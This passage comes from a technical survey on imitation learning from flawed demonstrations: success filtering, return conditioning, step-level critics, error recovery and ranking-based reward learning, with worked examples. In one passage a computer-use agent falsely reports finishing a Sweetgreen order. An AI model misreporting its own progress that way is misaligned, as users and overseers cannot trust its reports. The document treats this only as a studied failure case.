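Removing a recording removes everything in it, including the situations it covers and the way the person solved the task. Agia and colleagues found that the harm to the policy varies greatly between tasks. About 15% of the recordings were enough for lifting a cube, while on the nut task removing almost any recording made the policy worse.

Another experiment tested a case where the better method was rare. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, and the demonstrators slid the bin into place twice as often as they picked it up and moved it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the recordings slid the bin and failed every time. Two scores based on the consistency of the demonstrations ranked the more varied pick-up recordings lower, and policies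 trained on their selections kept sliding. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

Even correct demonstrations can teach the wrong thing in combination. In one set of error-free demonstrations of pulling a book from a shelf, the pull was usually horizontal when the background was white. The policy learned to pull horizontally whenever it saw white, even when another book was stacked on top, and succeeded in 44% of trials. Removing some of the demonstrations behind that association raised the success rate to 84%.

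Favoring unusual recordings doesn't solve the problem, because errors are unusual too. One diversity score that Xu and colleagues adapted for the nut task kept 75 recordings, 51 from inexperienced operators and two from experienced ones. The policy trained on them succeeded in 41.7% of runs, compared with 62.5% for one trained on 75 random recordings. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports better results with a different score, which generally beat random removal but did worse than most methods that used quality or trial runs.

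CUPID's scores reflected the value of picking up the bin because its trial runs used the bin with the changed weight. With the original bin, sliding would have worked, and the trials would have given no reason to prefer picking it up, which was the rarer method. The same problem arises in scoring a recording of an employee who saves a draft. Her recording is longer than her colleagues' and includes a step that most of them skip, and trial runs will show the value of that step only if the finance site times out during one of them.

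## Filtering by success and conditioning on return

Recorded outcomes, such as whether the finance department paid an expense claim, provide evidence that scores for smoothness or similarity don't use. A learner can use them in two ways. It can discard the failed attempts and clone the rest, or it can train on every attempt with the outcome as an extra input, then set that input to a good outcome when it does the task itself. Both methods favor a step if attempts containing it tend to end well, whether or not the demonstrator intended it.

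### The two formulas

Success filtering applies the ordinary behavior cloning objective to fewer recordings:

maximize Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ), over the steps of successful trajectories only

If outcomes are graded rather than simply good or bad, engineers keep the trajectories with the highest returns, such as the top 10%.

Return conditioning keeps every trajectory and gives the policy one more input, the return g(τ) of the trajectory each step came from:

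maximize Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, g(τ)), over the steps of all trajectories

A new attempt has no final return yet, so the user supplies a target f(s), and the policy chooses actions with probability π(a | s, f(s)).

With unlimited data, both methods reweight the demonstrators' behavior by Bayes' rule:

new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) × P(good outcome | s, a) / P(good outcome | s)

Here, old π(a | s) is how often the demonstrators took action a in state s. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives the formula for success filtering, where a good outcome is a success. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives it for return conditioning, where a good outcome is a return equal to the target. If the only possible returns are 1 for success and 0 for failure, conditioning on a return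 of 1 gives the same policy as success filtering.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known system for return conditioning. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sequences of states, actions and the return still to come. During use, it starts with a high target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. In one example, it was trained on random walks through a graph (a set of connected points) and found the shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target. The later system RvS applies the same idea with a simpler network.

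### A hundred logged claims

Suppose an office has logged 100 claims. In 50 of them, the employee took a careful route, checking the amount and saving a draft, and the finance department paid 90% of these claims in full. In the other 50, the employee took a careless route that skipped both steps, and the department paid 70% in full.

Filtering keeps 45 careful claims and 35 careless ones. A clone trained on these 80 recordings takes the careful route with a probability of 45/80, or 56.25%. Its success rate is

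0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.7 = 0.8125.

The employees succeeded 80% of the time, and most of the careless claims succeeded too, so discarding every failure gained only 1.25 percentage points.

A clone that always chose the more probable route would do better here, since it would always be careful and succeed 90% of the time. But this works because the two routes are equally common in the log. If 30 employees had been careful and 70 careless, filtering would keep 27 careful claims and 49 careless ones, so the clone would always be careless and succeed 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the employees.

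Filtering has no effect on errors that don't change the outcome. For example, the clone still copies accidental clicks on Travel if they don't affect payment. The formula also can't introduce a new action, because multiplying a frequency of zero by anything gives zero.

### What success filtering guarantees

Russo shows that the size of the gain depends on what he calls action-influence. This is the standard deviation of the success rates of the demonstrators' actions, divided by their average success rate, then squared. In the example, each route's success rate is 0.1 away from the average of 0.8, so the action-influence is (0.1/0.8)², or about 1.6%. This equals the relative gain, 1.25/80.

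He proves that this equality holds in every state, if the gain there means the relative improvement from choosing the next action by the new policy and then continuing as the demonstrators would. Both quantities also equal the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, a measure of how much the policy has changed:

Σ (new π − old π)² / old π = 2 × 0.0625² / 0.5 ≈ 1.6%

His main theorem shows that success filtering exactly solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods maximize the estimated improvement within a limited distance of the current policy, because the estimate becomes unreliable further away. Here the distance is the χ² divergence summed over the states that successful attempts pass through, and the limit is the action-influence summed in the same way. The limit follows from the recordings, so nobody has to choose it.

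The theorem implies that, from any state, the new policy's chance of success is at least the demonstrators' chance multiplied by (1 + action-influence), so filtering never makes the policy worse. When filtering fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the demonstrator chooses each equally often. Filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement.

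Filtering by success leaves rare actions rare, even when they always work. If only 2% of employees attach a certain document, and their claims always succeed while the average success rate is 80%, filtering raises the frequency of attaching it to only 2.5%.

Engineers can estimate the gain from filtering without new trials by measuring how much the filtered clone's predictions differ from those of a clone trained on all the demonstrations. A tiny difference means filtering achieved little.

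The guarantee applies to exact conditioning, which a network trained on a limited number of recordings only approximates. If the recordings come from several people, the learner's state must also include everything that has happened so far in the attempt. Suppose half the recordings come from experienced employees, who skip the draft, type fast enough to avoid the timeout, and succeed 90% of the time. The other half come from new employees, who save a draft, type slowly, and succeed 70% of the time. If the screen looks the same with or without a saved draft, a learner given only the current screen will sometimes skip the draft and then type slowly. If that combination always fails, while saving a draft and typing fast succeeds 90% of the time, the filtered learner succeeds about 64% of the time, compared with 80% in the recordings.

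Repeating the procedure can increase the gain. In each round, the learner does the task itself, keeps its successes and trains on them. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under fairly general conditions this approaches the best policy that uses only actions from the original recordings. In the example with 100 claims, the probability of the careful route after k rounds is

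0.9ᵏ / (0.9ᵏ + 0.7ᵏ).

The success rate is 85.6% after five rounds and 88.5% after ten. These figures are for a learner that knows the success rates exactly. In practice, each round requires a new batch of claims, some of which fail. Brun and Sun's proven upper limit on the number of rounds can be extremely large for tasks with several steps. They describe the method as slower than standard alternatives, though its small changes also make learning more stable.

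### When a high target selects for luck

When returns are graded, a common practice is to count a trajectory as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo warns that this replaces the true objective with a substitute, which can make the policy worse. He gives an exact formula for the gain in the true objective at each state:

gain using the substitute / gain using the true objective = √(substitute's action-influence / true action-influence) × correlation

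The correlation measures how closely the two objectives match on which actions are better than average. A threshold can help if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them roughly correctly. If the correlation becomes negative, the policy gets worse at the true objective.

Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often return values near 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable option and improves the policy much more than conditioning on the true objective does. If the threshold is too high, the reliable option rarely passes it, and the method selects the most erratic options because they occasionally do.

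A counterexample by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows the same problem for return conditioning. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, and the other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The demonstrators choose each action half the time. If the user asks for a return of 1, the only matching recordings are those where the second action happened to return 1, so the policy always chooses that action and averages 0.1 when it could have averaged 0.9.

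Russo describes a way to define success that preserves the true objective. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the engineer counts each recording as a success with a probability equal to its return. In the gambling example, this keeps 90% of the reliable recordings and 10% of the gambles. The resulting policy chooses the reliable action 90% of the time and has an average return of 0.82, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrators.

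An office might create the same problem by keeping only the fastest tenth of its successful claims. If employees save time by skipping checks, the filter selects claims where they skipped checks and succeeded by luck.

### When return conditioning finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- The recordings cover the target, so from every starting state a proportion of at least α has exactly that return.
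- The task is nearly deterministic, meaning that at each step the chance of an unexpected reward or next state is at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward received.

For a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

target − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

If nothing in the task is random and the target is the best possible return, the policy is optimal. A little randomness greatly weakens this guarantee. With eight steps, a 1% chance of a surprise at each step and one recording in ten reaching the target, the policy's return is only guaranteed to be within 7.68 of the best possible. The highest possible return is 8, so the guarantee is almost useless. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, but the gambling example shows that large losses do occur.

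Coverage is harder to achieve for longer tasks. If each step independently goes wrong 10% of the time, about 43% of eight-step recordings contain no errors, compared with about 1.5% of 40-step recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example in which the number of recordings required grows about tenfold for every two extra steps.

Sometimes no target return leads to a good policy. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but only 10% of demonstrators choose it, while the others choose an action that succeeds 10% of the time. In 100 attempts, each action produces nine successes on average. A policy conditioned on success therefore chooses the better action only half the time and succeeds 50% of the time.

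This is far below the 90% success rate that the best policy would achieve, but it is a large improvement on the demonstrators' 18%, and it matches Russo's formula exactly. The two papers' conclusions about similar methods differ so much mainly because Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the result with the best policy, while Russo compares it with the demonstrators.

### Combining the good parts of different recordings

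Both methods evaluate a whole trajectory by its outcome, so they can miss a solution whose parts appear in different recordings. In a counterexample adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one group of employees starts on the finance site's front page. Half of them click Travel and give up, and the other half click Claims and reach the form but forget the receipt, so none of them gets paid. A second group opens the form from a link in an email, attaches the receipt and gets paid.

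A learner that starts on the front page should click Claims, as some of the first group did, and attach the receipt, as the second group did. Success filtering discards the first group, which contains every example of how to get from the front page to the form. Return conditioning also fails. No recording that starts on the front page ends in payment, so the formula is undefined for that target.

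Methods based on dynamic programming can find this solution because they estimate the value of each state from what can follow it in any recording. The second group's recordings show that the form can lead to payment, which makes clicking Claims valuable even though everyone who clicked it failed.

A neural network might still act sensibly when the user asks for a return that wasn't in its training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. In an easy version, all the recordings from the starting area led to places where other recordings continued to the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, but Decision Transformer failed completely. Decision Transformer uses the whole history of the attempt, so it kept moving the way the recordings from the starting area did.

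When they added recordings that went in another direction from the start, RvS failed too. They concluded that in the easy version, RvS had followed the demonstrators' usual behavior until it reached a state where the requested return was informative.

### Results on standard datasets

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer with plain cloning and a method that estimates the value of each action. Decision Transformer did best when the learner received a reward only at the end. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the comparison with the same settings and added filtered cloning.

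Most of their tests used D4RL, a collection that includes recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. A D4RL score of 100 represents an expert policy. They moved each trajectory's rewards to its final step. Filtered cloning used the top 10% of trajectories. They also used two robomimic tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can. For these, filtering kept only the successful trajectories.

| Recordings | Plain cloning | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer |
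|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, from a mediocre policy | 53.9 | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| D4RL, from a policy's training up to that level | 14.6 | 69.4 | 58.7 |
| D4RL, mediocre and expert policies mixed | 47.7 | 104.6 | 104.3 |
| D4RL, average | 38.7 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Robomimic, average success rate | 45% | 89% | 86% |

Whether the learner used the outcomes at all mattered much more than how it used them. Filtered cloning beat Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, but the average difference was small compared with the variation between training runs. Decision Transformer also took about three times as long to train and had twice as many parameters. Omori and colleagues suggest that when the only reward comes at the end, the return gives the network little information beyond which trajectories are good.

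Discarding low-return recordings can lose useful information. When Omori and colleagues trained Decision Transformer only on the trajectories that passed their filter, its average D4RL score fell to 72.9, although its robomimic result rose to 91%. Filtering also requires choosing a cutoff. Chen and colleagues, who introduced cloning the top few percent of the data by return as a comparison, point out that finding the best percentage requires testing the resulting policies.

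Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming beat both approaches on most of the D4RL datasets they tried. Its advantage was largest in mazes, where the learner had to combine parts of different recordings. Return conditioning did well on 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations of handling a pen. Rewards were frequent, so the returns could reflect degrees of skill.

Computer programs produced all the recordings in the table. Success filtering would remove none of robomimic's human recordings, because all of them are successful even though the operators differed in skill.

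### An accidental push that completed the task

Successful recordings contain a disproportionate amount of good luck as well as good actions. Russo notes that a policy can imitate the actions but can't recreate the luck. In the example with 100 claims, suppose careless claims fail exactly when the site times out. None of the 35 careless recordings that pass the filter contains a timeout, so skipping the draft looks safe.

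*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an accident completed the task. The researchers trained an AI model to give short instructions to a simulated robot that pushes colored blocks around a table. The demonstrator was another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, which looked at the scene and chose each instruction. In this run, the robot had to move the other blocks away from one block that had to stay in place. At step 6, Gemini told the robot to move the blue cube, but the robot accidentally pushed a different block, the blue moon, and this completed the task.

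The run became part of a collection of expert trajectories, which recorded "move the blue cube" as the expert's choice and success as the result. A success filter would keep it. In the second stage of their training, Wu and colleagues use only successful trajectories and reward the learner for giving an instruction that matches the expert's. They don't say whether that stage included this run. If it did, they rewarded the learner for giving an instruction that had led to success only because the robot failed to follow it.

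In another run, the robot also moved the blue moon by accident, after an instruction to move the red moon. The task was unfinished, so the expert corrected the error in the next step, and the recording shows that the push was wrong. The run with the blue cube ended as soon as the task succeeded, so it contains no correction. That accident is still detectable because this system, unlike a recording of mouse clicks, stores each instruction separately from the movement that followed.

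## Judging and repairing single steps

The outcome of a whole attempt gives little information about any one step, as the accidental success in block pushing shows. If an office discards the recording of the expense claim because of its errors, it loses the correct route to the form and the saved draft, but if it keeps the recording, it also keeps the incorrect 118.40.

Attempts by AI agents are often even more mixed. *WebSTAR* (2025) reports that even leading computer-use agents take wrong or suboptimal actions in more than half of their steps, and that training another model directly on such attempts hurts its performance. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that successful attempts may contain wrong steps and failed ones correct steps. A learner that judges each step separately can use the correct steps in both.

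### How OpenCUA treats a wrong click

Many projects ask annotators for flawless recordings. Wang and colleagues argue that this limits an agent's ability to notice and correct errors, so for OpenCUA they accepted recordings with wrong steps and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, look for them afterward. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model compares the screenshots from just before and just after each action. It also checks whether the recorded action matches its written description.
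2. If the step was wrong or redundant, the model writes down why, and training skips the step. If the step was correct, the model describes what changed on the screen.
3. For each step, the model writes the reasoning that an agent should produce before acting. It sees the task, the screen, the earlier actions and the earlier comments, so it can mention a previous error and explain how to correct it.

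On the expense claim, training would probably skip the click on Travel but include the next step, going back, with an explanation such as "I opened Travel by accident," so that the agent would learn to correct the mistake without learning to make it.

The check for redundant steps is riskier because, like a progress score, it might flag saving a draft as wasted time, and the agent would then never practice that step.

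Wang and colleagues don't say whether a skipped step stays in the history the agent sees later, but their design implies that it does. The model that writes the reasoning receives the earlier actions and comments. A training example lists earlier actions as short text, usually with three screenshots, and the loss covers only the agent's output for the current step. Their example of the finished reasoning also refers to an earlier error and corrects it, which would make little sense if the error were missing from the history.

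Bu and colleagues describe the same arrangement explicitly. The objective is

maximize Σ ln π(aₜ | task, hₜ, sₜ), over the correct steps only,

where hₜ is the history before step t, including any errors. Deleting the errors from the history as well would leave the employee going back from a page she had never opened.

### What the OpenCUA ablation measured

To measure how much their reflective reasoning contributes, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 17,000 recordings, once with that reasoning and once with the shorter reasoning of an earlier system. They tested both versions on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks. The success rate was 15.3% with the reflective reasoning and 11.5% with the shorter reasoning.

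They conjecture that the improvement came from better self-correction. But the reflective reasoning also contains more planning, more reminders of earlier steps and predictions of what each action will do, and any of these could have helped. They don't report results for a version with the long reasoning but no comments on errors, or for one that also trains on the faulty steps. Chance may also explain part of the improvement, since three runs of one finished OpenCUA model on the same tasks ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%.

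An experiment by Bu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the comments on errors. They trained models on 100,000 steps each and varied where the steps came from. The success rate on OSWorld was 15.3% with steps from OpenCUA's human recordings that didn't involve reflecting on an error (the match with the other figure is a coincidence). It rose only to 16.1% when they replaced a tenth of these with steps that involved reflecting on the human demonstrators' errors, but reached 18.8% when the replacement steps involved reflecting on errors made by AI agents.

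This is likely because people and agents tend to make different kinds of errors. A demonstrator's corrections are most useful to a learner that will make similar errors.

### Filtering the steps of AI agents

Bu and colleagues produced their own data by letting agents attempt 20,000 tasks many times. Their system can restore the computer to an earlier point by replaying the actions that led there. In successful attempts, it looks for points where the agent often proposes a wrong next step and starts new attempts there. In failed attempts, it locates a likely error by comparing the attempt with others that branched off nearby. It then writes advice and lets an agent continue from the faulty state.

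Two critics, both AI models, then judge the individual steps. One checks whether a step fits a sensible plan, and it agreed with human judges 88.7% of the time. The other checks whether the agent carried out the step correctly, and it agreed with them 90.6% of the time. The system removes the steps the critics reject from both successful and failed attempts, but keeps the preceding history as context.

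The success rate on OSWorld depended heavily on the share of steps in this data that reflect on errors. It was highest, at 21.4%, when such steps made up 10% of the training set. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, which was worse than with none. Bu and colleagues suggest that too much reflection data leads to ineffective reflection, and found that even their final agents sometimes wasted steps on it.

### A retry as evidence of an error

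When a demonstrator tries again, it usually means the previous attempt went wrong. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use this to train a value model, which estimates a robot's progress through a task from recent camera images. The usual training target for frame t of a successful recording with T frames is t/T. This target keeps rising even if the robot drops a block halfway through, so the model learns to treat the drop as progress.

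Their method, ReTVL, requires someone to mark the moment when each correction begins. They don't ask annotators to mark where the error started or where the recovery ended, because people are more likely to disagree about those. Around each mark, the model learns from pairs of moments. A moment shortly before the mark should have a higher value than one at the mark, and so should a moment shortly after it. The loss for a pair is

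−w ln σ((V(better) − V(worse)) / c),

where V is the estimated value, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and c is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates the two. The weight w shrinks as the better moment gets further from the mark, because a distant moment is less certain to be better.

The policy then learns from every short stretch of the recording, but with different weights. If m is the average gain in value over a stretch and d is the standard deviation, the weight is

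(gain − m + 2d) / 4d, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A stretch with an average gain has a weight of 0.5, and one whose gain is at least two standard deviations below average has a weight of 0. Dropping a block therefore gets a low weight, and picking it up again gets a high one.

Qin and colleagues tested this on a real robot that picked up a spoon, stacked blocks, folded a towel and opened a drawer. They trained the value model on 30 marked recordings per task and used it to weight a separate set of 80 to 200 recordings. The average success rate was 80%, compared with 63% for weights from a model trained only on progress and 41% for plain cloning. ReTVL beat the progress-based weights by only three or four trials out of 20 on each task, but it did so on all four.

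On the expense claim, an annotator could mark the moment when the employee goes back from Travel, but the employee never retries the steps whose errors she didn't notice. Some repeated actions, such as the test pours of ice cream topping, are deliberate. The annotator has to distinguish these from retries after an error, because the method treats every mark as the low point of an error.

### Learning an action that nobody demonstrated

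Skipping a faulty step doesn't tell the learner what the demonstrator meant to do instead. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the learner consider actions close to the recorded one. They assume that the recorded action is a = a* + ε, where a* is the action the person meant and ε is an error. For every recorded action, they define a set C of candidates:

C(s, a) = all actions within a distance Δ of a.

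If someone hits an air hockey puck off-center, the set may include the movement that would have hit it in the middle. The method, Counter-BC, then minimizes

−Σ π̂(a′ | s) ln π(a′ | s), over all recorded pairs (s, a) and all candidates a′ in C(s, a).

Here, π is the policy, and π̂ is the same policy restricted to the candidates and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. For one recorded action, this loss equals

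H(π̂) − ln Z,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the candidates. The entropy H measures how undecided the policy is among them. The second term penalizes any probability outside the set.

Suppose the set contains only the recorded action and one neighbor. A policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always chooses the recorded action has a loss of 0, and so does one that always chooses the neighbor. A policy that always chooses an action outside the set has an infinite loss.

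So the loss rewards the policy for choosing decisively, but which candidate it chooses depends on the rest of the recordings. A neural network tends to give similar actions in similar situations, and the candidate sets for neighboring situations often overlap. The network can therefore learn one smooth rule whose actions fall within most of the sets, even if nobody demonstrated exactly that rule.

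#### The air hockey study

Twenty people used a joystick to make a robot arm hit a puck across a table. After a few minutes of practice, each recorded two minutes of play, which included misses and off-center hits. Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples amounting to 10 to 160 seconds of play. They compared Counter-BC with plain cloning and two methods that give less weight to inconsistent actions, training and testing each method 50 times.

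Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with any of the three other methods, and they took less time per hit. They also moved a shorter distance per hit than robots trained with two of those methods, but not the third, whose robots stayed close to their starting position and often missed the puck.

In simulations, Counter-BC scored 10% higher than plain cloning at driving through an intersection and 39% higher at balancing a pole. On the human recordings of robomimic's can task, it scored 21% higher. Training took about five times as long.

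One simulated demonstrator usually took the best action but occasionally added a random error. For this demonstrator, a method that concentrates on the most common action sometimes did better than Counter-BC. Considering nearby actions, as Counter-BC does, is most useful when many actions are slightly off.

The method also needs a measure of distance that reflects how similar two actions are. Numerical distance works for the speed of a robot's hand, but two clicks a few pixels apart on a screen can press different buttons. The amounts 118.40 and 181.40 differ only by two swapped digits but are 63 apart. Sagheb and Losey recommend a smaller Δ or a different measure of distance when nearby values have different meanings. No value of Δ would expose the wrong expense category, because an employee who always chooses Miscellaneous is already following a simple, consistent rule.

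#### When the simplest rule is too simple

At Δ = 0, Counter-BC is the same as behavior cloning. As Δ grows, simpler rules fit the recordings, until the method erases distinctions that the demonstrator intended. Sagheb and Losey illustrate this with a task in which the correct action is |s| − 0.5, which falls and then rises as s increases. If Δ is large enough, one action is in every candidate set, and the policy can output that action in every situation. With real demonstrators, performance improved as Δ grew from zero, then declined, and a value much too large could make performance worse than with behavior cloning.

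The method also has trouble when there are several right actions. If some people steer a robot to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, Sagheb and Losey expect the policy to settle on one side. This does little harm if both routes are equally good, but it is more serious if the demonstrators want different things, because the policy may learn only one person's task. Sagheb and Losey suggest first separating the recordings by goal, but that requires information about the goals that the recordings may not contain.

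### Keeping errors together with their recoveries

Flawless demonstrations don't show an agent how to recover from errors, so Hu and colleagues tested in *CUA-Recovery* whether recordings of recoveries can. They collected failed attempts by several agents and restored the computer to various points up to 25 steps after the error. A model then tried to complete the task from there, with hints about what had gone wrong. If it couldn't, a teacher model tried.

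They kept 8,577 continuations that completed the task and removed the hints. They then trained a model on these, giving it the faulty history as context and training it to produce only the recovery. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful attempts at the same tasks.

| Training data | Errors noticed after taking over a faulty attempt | Tasks solved from a clean start, in at least one of three runs |
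|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Errors followed by recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The recoveries helped much more than the successful attempts, even on tasks that began without an error. This is stronger evidence for keeping errors than OpenCUA's ablation, because the comparison group had the same amount of training on the same tasks. But a teacher model supplied the recoveries that the first model couldn't produce, which may have given them another advantage.

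Noticing an error was much easier than repairing it. When the trained model took over immediately after one of the original model's errors, it completed 4.7% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it completed none. Across six other agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the rest. Agents often noticed a problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of the consequences.

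### Errors that the next screen doesn't show

In one of these failures, a user asked an agent to place his usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. At step 3, the agent failed to open his order history, and it built on that error for the rest of the attempt. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

Such delays were common. Of the 619 failures that Hu and colleagues analyzed, 602 became evident before the recording ended, and 361 of those first became clearly evident at the last step. Overall, 78.1% of the errors took at least three steps to become evident.

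Hu and colleagues didn't run OpenCUA's check on these failures, but it would probably miss most of them. A model that also compares each action with the task could catch some of them earlier, but not an action that looks reasonable until later information shows it was wrong.

Hu and colleagues generated tasks for which they knew the correct value at every stage, so they could trace a failure back to the original error, the earliest harmful action that the agent hadn't undone. Recordings of ordinary office work don't come with such a reference. An office could supply part of one by giving the checker the receipts, the expense rules and the finance department's later decisions.

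## Learning to do better than the demonstrator

A learner can sometimes do better than everyone it watched by learning what makes one attempt better than another, then searching for behavior that is better by the same standard than any attempt it saw. Success filtering can't do this because it only changes how often the learner repeats recorded actions, and its gains are often small. A simpler way to beat individual demonstrators is to let their separate errors cancel out.

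### Averaging many weak chess players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next character in written records of online chess games. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules, and each was trained only on games between players rated below a certain limit. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

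They did this only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a network favors the most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it predicts for a player. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that exactly copies the mix of moves of the players it learned from can't beat the best of them if they all face the same positions, because its average result is the average of theirs.

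Suppose players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose at random among six bad moves, playing each 10% of the time. A network that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most probable move finds it every time. But if the players choose the same tempting but bad capture 50% of the time, the second network always plays the capture and does worse than they do.

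Sampling at low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can beat a single player whose errors are random, or a group whose members are each strong in different positions and play randomly in the others. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from a small share of positions.

The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues link this to the diversity of the games, which they found was necessary for the vote to help.

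### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

To get past errors that most demonstrators share, a learner needs some evidence of quality. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that uses a ranking:

1. Someone ranks the recorded attempts from worst to best. This person doesn't have to be able to do the task well.
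2. A neural network learns to give each state a reward, so that better attempts have a higher total.
3. A second network practices the task by reinforcement learning, with the learned reward in place of a true score.

For each pair of attempts, the loss in step 2 is

−ln [exp R(better) / (exp R(better) + exp R(worse))],

where R is the sum of the predicted rewards over an attempt. The fraction has the same form as the noisily rational formula, but here it describes the person who ranks the attempts. T-REX makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chose each action, and it doesn't even need a record of the actions.

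Suppose an expense form has five fields, and a manager ranks three claims that have one, two and three fields right. The learner can see the receipts, and its reward function gives w points for each correct field. The loss depends on w as follows:

| w | 1 right against 2 | 2 right against 3 | 1 right against 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 4.75 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
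| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Training therefore makes w positive. Under any positive w, the best claim has all five fields right, although nobody submitted such a claim. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so its reward would tend to be highest for claims with about three fields right.

The ranking also provides the kind of information beyond behavior that Armstrong and Mindermann proved is needed. A reward of zero for everything can fit any behavior, but it can't explain why the manager prefers one claim to another. In the table, the zero reward does worse than a positive w.

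T-REX compares short stretches of two attempts, which turns a dozen recordings into thousands of training pairs. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good attempt can contain a bad stretch. In most of their test games, Brown and colleagues also required the stretch from the better attempt to start no earlier than the stretch from the worse one, so that the network wouldn't learn to score the opening of a good game above the end of a poor one.

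### Results from 2019

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, old video games that researchers often use to test learning methods. For each game, they used twelve attempts by partly trained programs as demonstrations. They ranked the demonstrations by their true scores but did not show the scores to the learner.

The table below also includes D-REX, a later method that makes its own rankings. The two studies used different demonstrations, so each method's score is comparable only with the column before it. Both studies report the best of three training runs.

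| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

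T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games but scored zero in Hero, the most complex one. A version of behavior cloning did worse than the average demonstration in every game. T-REX was also tested on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. It clearly beat the demonstrations with two of them but gave mixed results with the third, where the learned reward matched the true reward less closely.

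The Q*bert score is weak evidence that the learner had inferred the goal. The learned reward predicted scores poorly in that game, and the learner did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

With recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human attempt in three games out of five. It also tolerated some errors in the ranking. On one of the simulated robots, it still performed well with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Paid online workers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using their comparisons, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games out of eight.

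Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the simulated robots' attempts by date, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. This usually worked about as well as the true ranking. An office could do the same with a new employee's first hundred claims. Her slips would probably become rarer, so the learned reward would favor claims without them. A false belief that she never corrected would affect early and late claims equally often, so the ranking would give no evidence against it.

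### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank attempts. Their method, D-REX, trains a clone on the demonstrations, then runs it on the task many times at different noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of replacing the clone's chosen action with a random one. At ε = 0.02 the clone behaves almost normally, and at ε = 1 it acts entirely at random. D-REX ranks the attempts from least to most noisy and uses the ranked attempts as input to T-REX.

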